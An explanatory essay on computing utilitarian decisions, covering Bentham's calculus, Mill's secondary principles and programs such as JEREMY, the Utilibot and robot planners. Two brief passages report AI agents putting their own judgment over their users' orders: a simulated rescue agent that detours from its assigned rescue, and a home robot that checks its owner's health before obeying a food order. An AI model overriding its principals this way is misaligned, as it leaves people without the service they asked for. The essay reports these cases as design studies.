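# Can Utilitarian Decisions Be Computed? Consequences, Criteria and the Ideal Observer

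## Utilitarianism as a procedure with steps

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories on which the rightness of actions ultimately depends only on welfare, meaning how well lives go for those who live them. Everyone's welfare counts equally. Its classic proponents were the English philosophers Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick. Of the major moral theories, it looks most like a set of instructions for a calculation. Bentham published a sequence of steps for it in 1789, and computer scientists have since asked what a machine would need to carry out such a calculation.

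Act utilitarianism is the version of utilitarianism closest to an instruction. *Act utilitarianism* (Eggleston, 2014) defines it as the view that an act is right if and only if no other act open to the agent would produce more total welfare. The total includes the welfare of every being capable of it, human or not, near or far, now or in the remote future. Plato's dialogues still please and annoy students, so on this view the moral value of what Plato did more than two thousand years ago is still changing. Only welfare counts towards the total, so an act's being a felony or disloyal matters only through its effects on someone's welfare.

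Eggleston's account of the choice can be set out as a procedure. The first step is to list the acts open to the agent, say seven. The second is to consider the whole world that would result from each act, and the third is to rank the seven worlds by the welfare they contain. If one world ranks first, the agent must do the act that leads to it. If several tie for first, any of the acts leading to them is right and the rest are wrong. The agent has to produce only the best world on the list, not the best world imaginable.

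The slogan "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" is confusing because it names two things to maximise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* points out that an act can make most people happier and still fail the utilitarian test if the others lose much more than the majority gains.

Since agents seldom know which world will follow from an act, a common variant of the theory weights each possible outcome by its probability. The quantity to maximise is then, in the definition that Effective Altruism Concepts gives, the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. In symbols:

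EU(a) = Σₒ p(o | a) × [w₁(o) + w₂(o) + … + wₙ(o)]

Here *a* is an act and *o* ranges over its possible outcomes. The term p(o | a) is the probability of an outcome given the act, and w₁(o) to wₙ(o) measure the welfare of persons 1 to *n* in that outcome. EU stands for expected utility, and the right act is the one with the highest EU. If we assign probability 1 to the outcome that would actually occur, the formula reduces to Eggleston's definition.

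### Bentham's calculus

Moral arithmetic is older than Bentham. In *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725), Francis Hutcheson made the virtue of an action proportional to the quantity of good it brings and the number of people who enjoy it, though he let the "dignity" of persons make up for numbers. He also offered a "universal Canon" for computing the morality of any action. Its first axiom was M = B × A, where M is the public good an agent produces, B is the agent's benevolence and A is the agent's abilities. Since B = M/A, if two people do equal good, the less able one has shown more virtue. These formulas measured the agent's character more than the act. Hutcheson cut them from the fourth edition, explaining that they had seemed useless and that some readers disliked them.

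Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), started from the claim that a community consists only of its members, so its interest can only be the sum of theirs. Chapter IV explains how to find that sum. The value of a pleasure or pain, considered by itself and for one person, depends on its intensity, its duration, its certainty or uncertainty, and its propinquity, meaning how soon it will come. Anyone judging an act must also consider fecundity, the chance that more sensations of the same kind will follow, and purity, the chance that sensations of the opposite kind will not. Bentham remarked that these two are strictly properties of the act, not of the pleasure. When an act affects more than one person, a seventh circumstance is added, extent, which is the number of people affected. A footnote to the chapter gives Bentham's memory verse, which begins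 "Intense, long, certain, speedy, fruitful, pure".

The evaluator starts with one of the people whom the act affects most immediately, and records the value of each pleasure, then each pain, that the act seems to produce at first. The evaluator then does the same for the pleasures and pains that come afterwards, which accounts for fecundity and purity. The balance of total pleasure against total pain is the act's good or bad tendency for that person. The evaluator repeats the process for everyone else whose interests seem to be at stake, then adds up the good balances, adds up the bad ones, and weighs the two totals against each other.

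Most of this fits easily into the modern formula. Certainty becomes the probability, intensity and duration go into the welfare numbers, and extent becomes the sum over persons. Fecundity and purity need no separate terms once the description of an outcome includes its later effects. Propinquity has no place in the formula unless someone adds a discount for delay, because a pleasure next year otherwise counts as much as the same pleasure today.

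Bentham's procedure also lacks a step for comparing alternatives. His six operations yield a balance for one act, and his first chapter calls an act conformable to utility when it tends to increase the community's happiness more than to diminish it. An act could pass that test even when a better one was available. Act utilitarianism requires repeating the whole process for each alternative and comparing the results.

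Chapter IV also gives no unit of intensity and no rule for trading a short, sharp pleasure against a long, mild one. As evidence that people already use the calculus, Bentham cites the price of land, which varies with how long the owner will hold it, how certain the possession is and how soon it begins. But he concedes that buyers never think of intensity, the hardest quantity to measure, because it depends on what each owner will do with the land.

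Bentham did not expect this process to be "strictly pursued previously to every moral judgment", or before every act of a legislature or court. He thought people should keep it in view, and that the closer their reasoning came to it, the more exact it would be. Later utilitarians developed this idea into a distinction between a criterion of rightness, which is whatever makes an act right, and a decision procedure, which is the method an agent uses to choose. Eggleston reports that many defenders of act utilitarianism now offer it only as a criterion, and recommend whichever decision procedure would lead to the most welfare.

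### What counts as an algorithm

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that turns an input into an output without further judgement. Donald Knuth's textbook *The Art of Computer Programming* gives it five features. It must stop after finitely many steps, and each step must have one precise meaning. It takes its inputs from a stated set of objects and produces an output that stands in a stated relation to them. Its operations must also be basic enough for a person to do exactly with pencil and paper. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is an example. It divides the larger number by the smaller, replaces the larger with the smaller and the smaller with the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is zero. Starting from 544 and 119, it reaches 17 in a few rounds.

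Knuth notes that Euclid's operations would fail the pencil-and-paper condition if the inputs were the lengths of physical lines, because nobody can state such a length exactly. If the intensity of a pleasure cannot be stated exactly either, any calculation with it will have to use rounded figures from the start.

The question of whether a machine can compute utilitarian decisions may mean any of three things, which are easy to confuse.

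Asking whether utilitarian decisions can be computed may be asking whether anyone has stated the utilitarian rule completely. Knuth contrasts algorithms with cookery recipes, where "add a dash of salt" is good enough for a cook but doesn't specify whether the salt goes on top or at the side. "Produce the most welfare" is incomplete in the same way until somebody says what welfare is and whose welfare counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on consequentialism lists eleven separate claims within classic utilitarianism, and a person could accept most of them while rejecting others, so a programmer would have to settle each one.

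A definite question may have no algorithm that answers it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes the classic case. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no mechanical method can decide, for every formula of standard first-order logic, whether it is provable. Logicians call such problems undecidable.

Even when an algorithm exists, it may take too long to be useful. A finite procedure would settle whether White can always win at chess, but Knuth thought it a safe bet that nobody now living would see it finish. Computer scientists call a problem tractable when the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input.

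The remedies differ too. A faster machine helps when an algorithm is slow, but not when a problem has no algorithm or an instruction is unfinished.

### From options to a choice

Gips (1991), in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, listed what a robot would need to reason from consequences: ways to describe the situation, generate possible actions, predict what each would lead to, and evaluate the result. The robot would then pick the action with the best result. Evaluation involves two different jobs, putting a number on each person's welfare and combining the numbers. Separating them gives five steps.

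| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A description of the agent's situation | A list of available acts |
| Prediction | The list of acts and knowledge of how the world works | Possible outcomes of each act, with probabilities |
| Measurement | The outcomes, a list of who counts and a criterion of value | A welfare number for each person in each outcome |
| Addition | The welfare numbers and the probabilities | One total for each act |
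| Choice | The totals | The act with the highest total, or a tie |

In an invented example, a nurse has one dose of a painkiller and two patients, Ann and Bob. The listed options are to give the dose to Ann or to give it to Bob. Splitting the dose cannot be chosen, because the procedure compares only the listed options. The drug is certain to work for Ann. It has a 50 per cent chance of working for Bob, and if it fails, it will make him slightly worse.

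The next step is measurement. Ann's relief is worth 5 units, and her husband, who sits up with her at night, gains 1. Bob is in much greater pain, so success would be worth 16 to him and failure −2. Giving the dose to Ann comes to 6, and giving it to Bob comes to 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × (−2) = 7, so Bob gets the drug.

The last two steps took one line of arithmetic, and everything a critic might contest came before them. If Bob's chance is 40 per cent instead of 50, his total falls to 5.2 and Ann gets the dose. If his chance stays at 50 per cent but his relief is worth 12 units instead of 16, his total falls to 5 and Ann again gets the dose.

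Adding up people's good involves a moral choice about how much each person counts. Gips writes the general form as a weighted sum, in which each person's good is multiplied by a weight. An egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everybody else 0, while an altruist gives himself 0. Someone worried about justice might give extra weight to the badly off. Utilitarians weight everyone equally, which is easy to program but is still a moral commitment. They disagree over whether to maximise the total or the average. This makes no difference in the nurse's case, but it can matter a good deal when an act affects how many people there will be.

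The more serious disputes concern two inputs to the earlier steps. The prediction step needs knowledge of consequences, and by the definition of act utilitarianism this means all of them. Bentham does not say when to stop tracing later pleasures and pains. How much knowledge the step needs also depends on which consequences matter morally. If the actual consequences matter, the step needs facts that nobody has at the moment of choice. If only the consequences the agent foresees matter, the agent already has the knowledge needed. Gips thought it extremely difficult to write a program that predicts the effects of an action in the world, but he placed the ethical part of the robot in the function that evaluates situations.

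That function depends on a criterion of value. Bentham's was pleasure and the absence of pain. Mill kept pleasure but ranked some kinds of pleasure above others. Other utilitarians count satisfied preferences, and some philosophers in the same tradition add knowledge, friendship or freedom as goods in their own right. Someone also has to decide who counts, and Gips's list of doubtful cases includes people in terminal comas, whales and robots.

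Whatever the criterion, its numbers must be comparable between people. An observer can learn which of two things Ann prefers by watching what she chooses, but cannot tell from her choices whether her preference is stronger than Bob's. Gips called this "a tremendous problem of measurement". He had at first found consequentialist theories the most suitable for a robot, but because of this problem, theories built on rules of conduct, such as "don't deceive" and "keep your promise", seemed to him to offer more hope.

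## Programs that have carried out the calculation

Most of the people who went on to write utilitarian programs got round Gips's measurement problem by asking a human being for the numbers.

### JEREMY

An early example is JEREMY, a program that shares Bentham's first name. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) explain that they began with hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that is most clearly an attempt to make ethics computable. On this theory, welfare is pleasure minus displeasure.

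A user of JEREMY describes an act and names a person it would affect. The user then chooses one of five descriptions of what that person would feel, from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable", and says whether the feeling is very likely, somewhat likely or not very likely. The user does this for every person and every act. JEREMY converts the five descriptions to 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and the three likelihoods to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. It multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds the products for each act, and displays the act with the highest total, or several acts if they tie.

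Here is an invented case with two people and two acts.

| | Act A | Act B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | Very pleasurable, somewhat likely: 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | Somewhat pleasurable, very likely: 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 |
| Ben | Somewhat displeasurable, very likely: −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 | Very displeasurable, not very likely: −2 × 0.2 = −0.4 |
| Total | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Act B wins. If the programmers had coded "very" as 3 instead of 2, act A would score 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7 and act B would score 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so act A would win even though the user's answers were the same. Act A wins whenever "very" counts for more than about 2.3 times as much as "somewhat". The likelihoods matter too. With "very" still coded as 2, the two acts would tie at 0.4 if "somewhat likely" meant 0.6. The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends on the coding, and nothing in the words "very pleasurable" settles whether the number should be 2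 or 3.

A five-point scale also loses information. In the earlier example of the nurse with one dose of painkiller, Bob's relief was worth 16 units and Ann's was worth 5, and Bob got the drug by 7 to 6. A user of JEREMY might well rate both kinds of relief "very pleasurable" and the gain to Ann's husband "somewhat pleasurable". Treating Ann would then score 1.6 + 0.8 = 2.4 and treating Bob 2 × 0.5 = 1, so Ann would get the drug.

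Anderson and colleagues were nevertheless optimistic about machines. They argued that an ideal version of such a program would do the arithmetic strictly, where people only estimate, and would be impartial and consider all possible actions. They concluded that machines can follow the theory at least as well as people, and perhaps better, "given the same data that human beings would need".

That condition matters a great deal. JEREMY compares only the acts that its user thinks to enter. It gives everyone's pleasure the same weight, but a user who rates his own mild annoyance as "very displeasurable" can still bias the result in his own favor. Its strict arithmetic is only a small advantage because the sums are so short.

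The team still gave up hedonistic act utilitarianism because they thought it conflicted with the intuitions of expert ethicists, not because of any problem with computing it. They thought it met their other three requirements, which were that a theory be consistent, give an answer in every dilemma and be workable in practice. But it can permit violating a person's rights whenever that would probably produce the most net good, as when killing one unimportant person would save five important ones.

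They turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties, such as keeping promises and not causing harm, any of which a stronger duty can override. Ross gave no procedure for settling conflicts between duties, so the team used machine learning to derive one from cases on which ethicists agree. Anderson and Anderson, in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, describe the result for a doctor whose patient refuses treatment. From the right answers to four of the 18 possible cases, the computer derived a rule that gave the right answer in the other 14. Under this rule, the doctor should challenge the refusal if it is not fully autonomous and if accepting it would either allow some harm or deprive the patient of a great benefit. The new system still used numbers from −2 to 2 that people had to supply, but the numbers now measured how far an act satisfied or violated a duty.

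A theory's faults as a guide for people may not be faults in a guide for machines. Grau (2009), in *There is no ‘I’ in ‘Robot’*, takes the worry about rights seriously but thinks it premature to reject utilitarian robots altogether. He also considers the philosopher Bernard Williams's complaint that utilitarianism requires people to set aside the attachments and projects that make their lives their own. Grau points out that a robot's designer can leave such projects out. This seems right, but it doesn't resolve the worry about rights, because a utilitarian robot would still kill one person to save five.

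Grau also discusses a rescue in the film *I, Robot*, where a robot saves a man with a 45 per cent chance of survival instead of a girl with an 11 per cent chance. He suggests that a better utilitarian might have tried to save the girl, who had more life ahead of her and more people to mourn her. That would be right only if saving her were worth a little over four times as much as saving him (0.45 ÷ 0.11 ≈ 4.1). The robot's choice therefore depends on the relative value of saving each of them, which somebody has to specify.

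### The Utilibot

Cloos (2005), in *The Utilibot Project*, proposed measuring welfare with instruments. The Utilibot was a household robot that Cloos had designed but not built. It would mop floors, make tea and clean worktops while looking after its owner's health. In the first version, welfare meant the healthy functioning of one person's body. Cloos answered the objection that nobody can calculate all the consequences of an act by saying that utilitarianism provides the criterion of rightness, while decision theory provides the procedure for choosing.

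His main example is a stroke. The robot's owner wears a portable monitor, developed by NASA, that sends the robot data on heart rhythm, blood pressure, temperature, breathing and blood oxygen. The owner also completes a detailed medical questionnaire, and a short period of monitoring establishes what is normal for that person.

The readings go into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node stands for a variable and each arrow runs from a cause to an effect. Each node has a table that gives the probability of an effect given its causes, such as the probability of a stroke given high blood pressure. These figures come from experts, case studies and medical statistics, and are adjusted to the owner using the questionnaire. The network links the owner's condition at one moment to their condition at the next, so the robot can estimate their future health. If the heart trace changes in a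 way typical of a stroke and the owner complains of numbness, the robot can work out the probability of a stroke given those signs and the owner's medical history.

The robot uses another Bayesian network to map hazards in the home. This network holds figures such as the probability of a fall given a wet floor. An owner who gets up during a stroke and crosses a freshly mopped kitchen is at risk from both the stroke and the wet floor.

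A decision network then joins the two models and adds the robot's possible acts and the utility of their outcomes. For a stroke, the acts are calling the emergency services, giving an aspirin, giving oxygen through a mask and sending the readings to a hospital. Utilities range from −1000 for death to +1000 for optimal vital signs. A body temperature above 108°F counts as death, and Cloos suggests −800 for a fever of 104°F. Since nobody could list every combination of readings, he groups outcomes by their attributes and lets the harms accumulate.

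Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a stroke is 10 per cent, and that the owner's condition scores −700 after an untreated stroke, −200 after a treated one and +800 if there is no stroke. Waiting scores 0.1 × (−700) + 0.9 × 800 = 650, and calling an ambulance scores 0.1 × (−200) + 0.9 × 800 = 700, so the robot calls. Given these outcome scores, it would call however small the chance of a stroke was, because a false alarm doesn't affect the owner's vital signs, which are all the scale measures. The scale leaves out the owner's irritation and the harm to another patient who needed the same ambulance.

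The aspirin example shows how much depends on the medical figures. Cloos lists aspirin among the robot's "non-threatening actions". Aspirin can help if a clot caused the stroke, but it can make the stroke worse if the cause was bleeding, and a heart monitor cannot show which it was.

The decision network handles single choices. For a sequence of choices, the design uses a planner that models the problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the probability of moving from one state to another after each act, and a reward for each state. An algorithm called policy iteration then finds the best act for every state the robot might enter. The designer's choice of rewards determines how the robot trades off speed against safety. In the stroke case, the designer gives a high reward for reaching the telephone or the patient and a heavy penalty for every other state, so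 that the robot does not take a slow, cautious route through the house.

Cloos argues that his scale is not arbitrary, because healthy values for vital signs are facts about the human species. These facts help justify the two ends of the scale but not the points between them. Suppose the fever at −800 would last if the robot did nothing, and the only treatment has an 89 per cent chance of killing the owner and an 11 per cent chance of restoring perfect health. The treatment scores −890 + 110 = −780, so the robot should give it. Few owners would agree, and facts about normal temperature don't establish that the fever belongs at −800 rather than −300.

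In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025) similarly object, in discussing the Utilibot, that utilitarianism used alone puts every outcome on a single numerical scale without any agreed method for doing so. If an injury scores −10 and a death −100, ten injuries are as bad as a death, which they think is counterintuitive. A utilitarian could accept that some number of injuries is as bad as a death and dispute only the number, but would still need a way to find it.

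Cloos planned two further versions. Utilibot 2.0 would add pleasure and pain, using a health questionnaire to learn how the owner's life feels to them. It would allow for faulty sensors by assigning a probability to each state it might be in, and it would promote welfare as well as protect it, for instance by suggesting exercise or listening to the owner's troubles. Utilibot 3.0 would aim at something close to happiness. Because much of a person's happiness depends on other people, it would use game theory to take a second person into account. The design therefore doesn't add up welfare across different people, which is what makes a theory utilitarian, until the third version, and that version covers only two people.

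### A definition without typed-in values

The user of JEREMY supplies how much pleasure each person will feel, and the designer of the Utilibot sets the value of a fever. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models*, tried to define total welfare using only a physical description of a world. Preference utilitarianism takes welfare to be the satisfaction of preferences. Earlier formal versions of it start with a list of agents and their preferences, as though these came from outside the physical world. Oesterheld wanted the definition itself to determine which things have preferences and what those preferences are.

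His model world is a cellular automaton, usually a grid of cells, each in one of a few states, such as black or white. A fixed rule determines each cell's next state. A "structure" is a pattern on any finite set of cells, and a "history" is the world's whole sequence of states. This description doesn't include people, so the definition has to specify which patterns count as people.

Start with one structure *s*, at one moment, and one possible goal. Oesterheld represents a goal as a utility function *u*, which gives a number to every possible history. He asks how probable it is that something choosing *s* was trying to maximise *u*. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the answer:

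P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)

P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser with goal *u* would have picked *s*, so it is high when *s* is good at bringing *u* about. It is lower if many other structures would do equally well, which is why we don't say an object desires disorder merely because disorder increases around it. P(u) is how plausible the goal is before we look at the structure, and Oesterheld suggests treating simple goals as more plausible than complicated ones. P(s) is the overall probability of the structure.

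The welfare of *s* in a history *h* is then an average over all possible goals, weighted by these probabilities:

W(s, h) = Σᵤ P(u | s) × u(h)

The last step adds up W for every structure at every moment of the history. The better of two histories is the one with the larger sum. Nobody has to specify which patterns are alive or conscious. For a pattern like a stone, most of the probability should fall on goals that all histories satisfy equally, and such goals don't affect the comparison.

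The list of who counts is still strange, because every finite set of cells enters the sum separately, including a creature, its left half, and the creature plus one cell of empty space. A grid of 10 by 10 cells has 2¹⁰⁰ such sets, about 10³⁰, at each moment, and a pattern that persists for a thousand moments is counted a thousand times. Oesterheld warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total, and that this is hard to check because the total is hard to calculate.

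He says that the formalisation is "not immediately applicable", even to simulated automata. It includes sums over all structures and all possible utility functions, and his suggested measure of simplicity is incomputable, meaning that no algorithm produces its values. The sum may be infinite or depend on the order of its terms. Applying the definition to our own world would require translating it into real physics and having full information about every particle. P(s | u) also presupposes an account of rational choice, which philosophers still disagree about.

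Some choices are also left to people. Oesterheld describes the prior probabilities as ultimately subjective, and his definition leaves them open. He also sets aside the comparison of one individual's utility with another's. The functions *u* and 2*u* express the same preferences, but 2*u* counts double in the sum. In a companion text, Reducing Suffering's *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism*, he defends choosing this theory despite the difficulties, arguing that other ethical systems are probably very hard to formalise and more likely to lead to results that seem bad.

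### Utilitarian programs since JEREMY

Most later programs resemble JEREMY more than Oesterheld's work. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes consequentialism as a popular choice, perhaps the most popular. According to *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022), nearly all the consequentialist programs use act utilitarianism.

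Many of these systems take the utilities as given. A logic program by Berreby and colleagues forbids an act if another has a greater weight, but Zhong and colleagues note that it does not specify where the weights come from. They make the same point about *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*, in which Limarga, Song and colleagues offer several ways of combining the values within a plan but do not say what the values are. Programmers who do define utility often use health or the number of deaths, and Zhong and colleagues observe that life-or-death cases help to avoid ambiguity.

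Robot planners usually work in the same way. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) assigns a utility to each action and each fact in every planning problem. On the consequentialist view, the value of a plan is the sum of the utilities of the facts that hold at the end. Pain that someone suffers and recovers from before the plan ends therefore does not count, unless the programmer includes a fact that records it.

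Some robots do part of the prediction themselves. Zhong and colleagues describe one by Winfield and colleagues that simulates the consequences of each possible action and rates the danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). A home robot by Van Dang and colleagues scores each action from −5 to 5 on each of Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics, which concern protecting humans, obeying them and self-preservation, and picks the action with the highest total. If its owner orders food, it looks up the owner's health in a table before deciding whether to obey. These robots calculate as utilitarians do, but some of their points are for obedience, which utilitarianism does not value for its own sake.

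Kolker and colleagues work through a complete calculation for one case. Hal, who has diabetes, has lost his insulin, and his neighbour Carla has some in her house. His next delivery is two hours away, and each hour that he waits, he has a 60 per cent chance of dying. If he takes Carla's insulin, there is a 60 per cent chance that both live, a 15 per cent chance that only Hal dies, a 15 per cent chance that only Carla dies, and a 10 per cent chance that both die. Each death counts as −10, so taking the insulin immediately has an expected score of −5. Waiting for both hours gives Hal an 84 per cent chance of dying and scores −8.4, while waiting for one hour and then taking the insulin scores −8. On this calculation, Hal should take the insulin at once. The calculation gives no weight to the theft itself or to who owns the insulin. Kolker and colleagues wanted a planner that could take account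 of such things, so theirs can apply other moral theories alongside utilitarianism.

One of the newest utilitarian agents did badly by a standard that a utilitarian would care about. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, simulated a rescue vehicle on a grid of 20 by 20 cells with five victims, one of whom a user had assigned it to save. Each victim had a deadline of 45 time units, and the vehicle could carry two people. The utilitarian agent scored a situation by this formula:

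U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

Whenever an unassigned victim was within five cells, the agent compared its present score with the score it would have after picking that victim up, and made the detour if the new score was higher. Five ordinary moves subtract 5 points and a passenger adds 50, so a short detour usually raises the score unless someone's deadline runs out on the way.

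Across 1,000 random scenarios in which hazardous cells slowed the vehicle down, this agent rescued many more people than one that simply followed orders, but it completed the assigned rescue least often. It also saved fewer people than an agent that used the same formula but was banned from picking up victims in hazard zones. The agent that saved the most people on average had that ban and made a detour only if it could still reach the assigned victim in time.

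This result counts against the detour rule more than against utilitarianism. The agent checked whether a detour would improve on its present situation, but did not compare the detour with other courses of action. Bentham's six operations also omit this comparison. An act utilitarian would have to compare whole rescue missions, and might find that keeping the assignment usually saves more lives.

Language models have made it possible to write the instructions in ordinary prose. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a written constitution for a consequentialist agent. The constitution tells the agent to bring about the best outcomes "given a specified theory of value", and allows it to rank outcomes by total welfare, by average welfare or with extra weight for the worse off. Somebody must make these choices before a program like JEREMY can run, but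 an agent that can interpret prose could start work before they are made. It would then have to make them itself, perhaps differently on different occasions.

### What people supplied

In all of these systems, the values came from people at some point. In JEREMY they came partly from the user, in the Utilibot and the rescue vehicle they came from the designers, and in Oesterheld's definition they enter through the prior probabilities.

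| System | Acts to compare | Probabilities | Welfare numbers | Who counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEREMY | The user enters them | The user picks a phrase and the programmers' code turns it into a number | The user picks a phrase and the programmers' code turns it into a number | Anyone the user enters |
| Utilibot 1.0 | The designer provides a stock of tasks and emergency responses | Experts and medical statistics, with updates from sensors | The designer's scale for vital signs, and the designer's rewards | One owner |
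| Oesterheld's definition | None; it ranks whole histories | Priors over goals and structures, which someone must choose | The definition infers them from structures, using the priors | Every structure at every moment |
| Rescue vehicle of Muñoz-Avila and colleagues | The assigned task, and detours within five cells | None; the agent projects one result for each detour | The researchers' weights of 100, 50 and −100 | Five simulated victims |

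## Mill's answer to the complaint that there is no time to calculate

JEREMY and the Utilibot calculate at the moment of choice. People seldom have time for that, and by the middle of the nineteenth century this lack of time had become a common objection to utilitarianism. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill reports the objection that "there is not time, previous to action, for calculating and weighing" an act's effects on the general happiness.

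Mill compares the complaint to saying that nobody can live by Christianity because there is no time to read through the Old and New Testaments before every act. Christians do their reading beforehand, and Mill argues that utilitarians can prepare too, because people have had "the whole past duration of the human species" in which to learn what different kinds of act tend to do. A man tempted to take someone's property or life does not have to consider for the first time whether theft and murder damage human happiness. Mill adds that even if he did, he would probably not find the question very puzzling.

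Mill thinks that people who agreed on happiness as the test of morality would teach the young everyday moral rules based on past experience of what promotes it, and would back those rules with law and public opinion. He calls these rules secondary principles and compares them to landmarks and signposts, which a traveller can use without losing sight of the destination. The rules can be improved, and Mill thinks philosophers could already improve the accepted moral code on many subjects. But he rejects ignoring the rules and testing every act directly against the first principle.

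When secondary principles conflict, as when keeping a promise would mean leaving someone in danger, the agent has to apply the first principle directly and ask which course would produce more happiness. Mill counts this as an advantage over systems in which each moral law has independent authority, since those systems have no way to settle a conflict between two laws. He also expects the calculation to be short. Only about one person in a thousand can affect the public at large, so most people need to consider only the few individuals their act concerns and check that they are not violating anyone else's rights.

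### Calculation done in advance

Mill's best-known illustration is navigation, which is based on astronomy even though sailors cannot stop to calculate the *Nautical Almanac*. They "go to sea with it ready calculated", and Mill argues that people likewise go through life with their minds made up on the common questions of right and wrong.

The *Nautical Almanac*, published in Britain since 1767, tabulates the predicted positions of the sun, the moon and other heavenly bodies. A navigator of Mill's time could measure the angle between the moon and a star, look up the Greenwich time at which they would be that far apart, and compare it with local time to find the ship's longitude. Astronomers had done the long part of the calculation on land before the voyage, but the navigator still had to take the measurement and do a shorter calculation.

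Programmers make the same trade when they store the answers to a calculation in a table. The program runs faster, but it handles only the cases somebody thought to include, and it repeats any mistake in the table.

Moral rules are riskier than an almanac in both respects. An astronomer knows in advance which dates the table must cover, but nobody can list all the situations in which people will have to choose. The astronomer also derives every entry from the same laws of motion, whereas people arrived at the rule against lying through experience, without deriving it from a general theory of happiness. Much of the calculation that Mill relies on therefore never took place as a calculation. Errors in an almanac also tend to be noticed, because ships turn up in the wrong place, while a bad moral rule can last for centuries.

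An invented example shows when following a rule is better than calculating. Suppose someone has 100 promises to keep or break. Keeping the promise is best in 95 cases and loses 10 units of welfare in each of the other five, so always keeping promises loses 50 units. Calculating correctly in every case would avoid that loss but take time and effort equivalent to 1 unit per case, or 100 in all, so the rule is better. Now suppose keeping the promise in one of the five exceptional cases leads to a death, which counts as a loss of 1,000 units. Always keeping promises then loses 1,040 units, and calculating every time is far better. Someone who could spot that one case at a glance and follow the rule in the other 99 would lose only 40.

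The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill’s Moral and Political Philosophy* reads Mill as saying that people should mostly follow a secondary principle automatically if it generally gives the best result and nobody can reliably and efficiently identify the exceptions beforehand. On this reading, they should still review the principle from time to time, and set it aside when it conflicts with another or when following it would clearly do much worse than breaking it.

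Conflicts between rules are easy to notice because the rules give different answers. When only one rule applies and its answer is bad, nothing in the rule shows that the answer is bad. To catch such cases, people have to check the consequences at least roughly, which uses up some of the time that the rule was supposed to save.

Another solution is to put the exceptions in the table, and Mill's treatment of lying comes close. He considers truthfulness one of the most useful rules. But he allows people to withhold facts from a criminal, or bad news from someone dangerously ill, when a denial is the only way to spare somebody great and undeserved harm. He wants people to recognise such exceptions openly and, if possible, to define their limits. But each exception makes the rule longer. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, points out that rules take time and effort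 to teach and learn, and that beyond some point the added burden of a larger or more complicated set outweighs the benefit. A computer can store far more exceptions than a person can remember, so the best rules for a machine might be much longer than the best rules for people.

### A simulation of stored rules

Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* (2022), measured how much computation an agent saves by storing its answers. Their artificial world had ten situations, each with a set of possible actions. Each action had a fixed value, a whole number drawn at random between −40 and +40, which an agent could learn only by performing the action. Each agent made 300 decisions, and the researchers counted the steps its algorithm took, giving every step equal weight.

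They compared three algorithms. The first tried every action in a situation once and stored the values. Whenever the situation came up again, it went through all the stored values and chose the action with the highest. The second chose the first action it found with a positive value. The third explored as thoroughly as the first, but then stored the best action as a rule of the form "in situation X, do Y", which it followed from then on.

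All three algorithms began to level off after about 100 decisions. The one that accepted any positive value was much faster than the one that compared everything, but its results were only satisfactory. The rule-storing algorithm reached the same optimum as the full comparison with about a twentieth of the computation.

This result is almost a matter of logic. The values in this world never change, so an agent that compares them again will get the same answer, and storing that answer saves steps and cannot cause a mistake. The figure of a twentieth would change if each situation offered more actions or came up more often. The model illustrates how an almanac saves time, but it cannot illustrate the errors an almanac can cause, because no situation is new or ambiguous, no two rules conflict, and the whole effect of an action appears at once as a number. Stenseke and Balkenius say that real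 environments are far more complex, and that training a system or fitting it with sensors might take far more resources than making the moral choice.

The model includes the harm done in gaining experience, which Mill passes over. The exploring agents have to perform every action once, including any worth −40, and Stenseke and Balkenius recommend this strategy only where no action would be devastating. Humanity also learned about murder from murders that were committed, but later generations can use that knowledge without repeating the harm.

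A stored rule can also improve the result if it replaces a poor calculation. For example, a ban on hazard-zone pickups improved the results of Muñoz-Avila and colleagues' rescue vehicle.

Hooker gives several reasons for rules besides lack of time. People often don't know all their options or what might follow from them, and the effort of finding out can outweigh the benefit of a better choice. Someone who spends months comparing two cheap bicycles, while losing 45 minutes a day by walking to work, loses more than they could gain by choosing the better one. People also tend to calculate in their own favour. And if everyone knew that others would steal or break promises whenever they had convinced themselves it was for the best, there would be very little trust. A faster calculator would deal with the delay but would not supply missing information, and people might still distrust a promise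 from someone who would break it for a small gain in total welfare.

### The criterion and the procedure

Mill's reply assumes that the criterion of rightness can differ from the decision procedure a person uses. R. Eugene Bales stated this distinction in a 1971 paper that later writers treat as the standard source.

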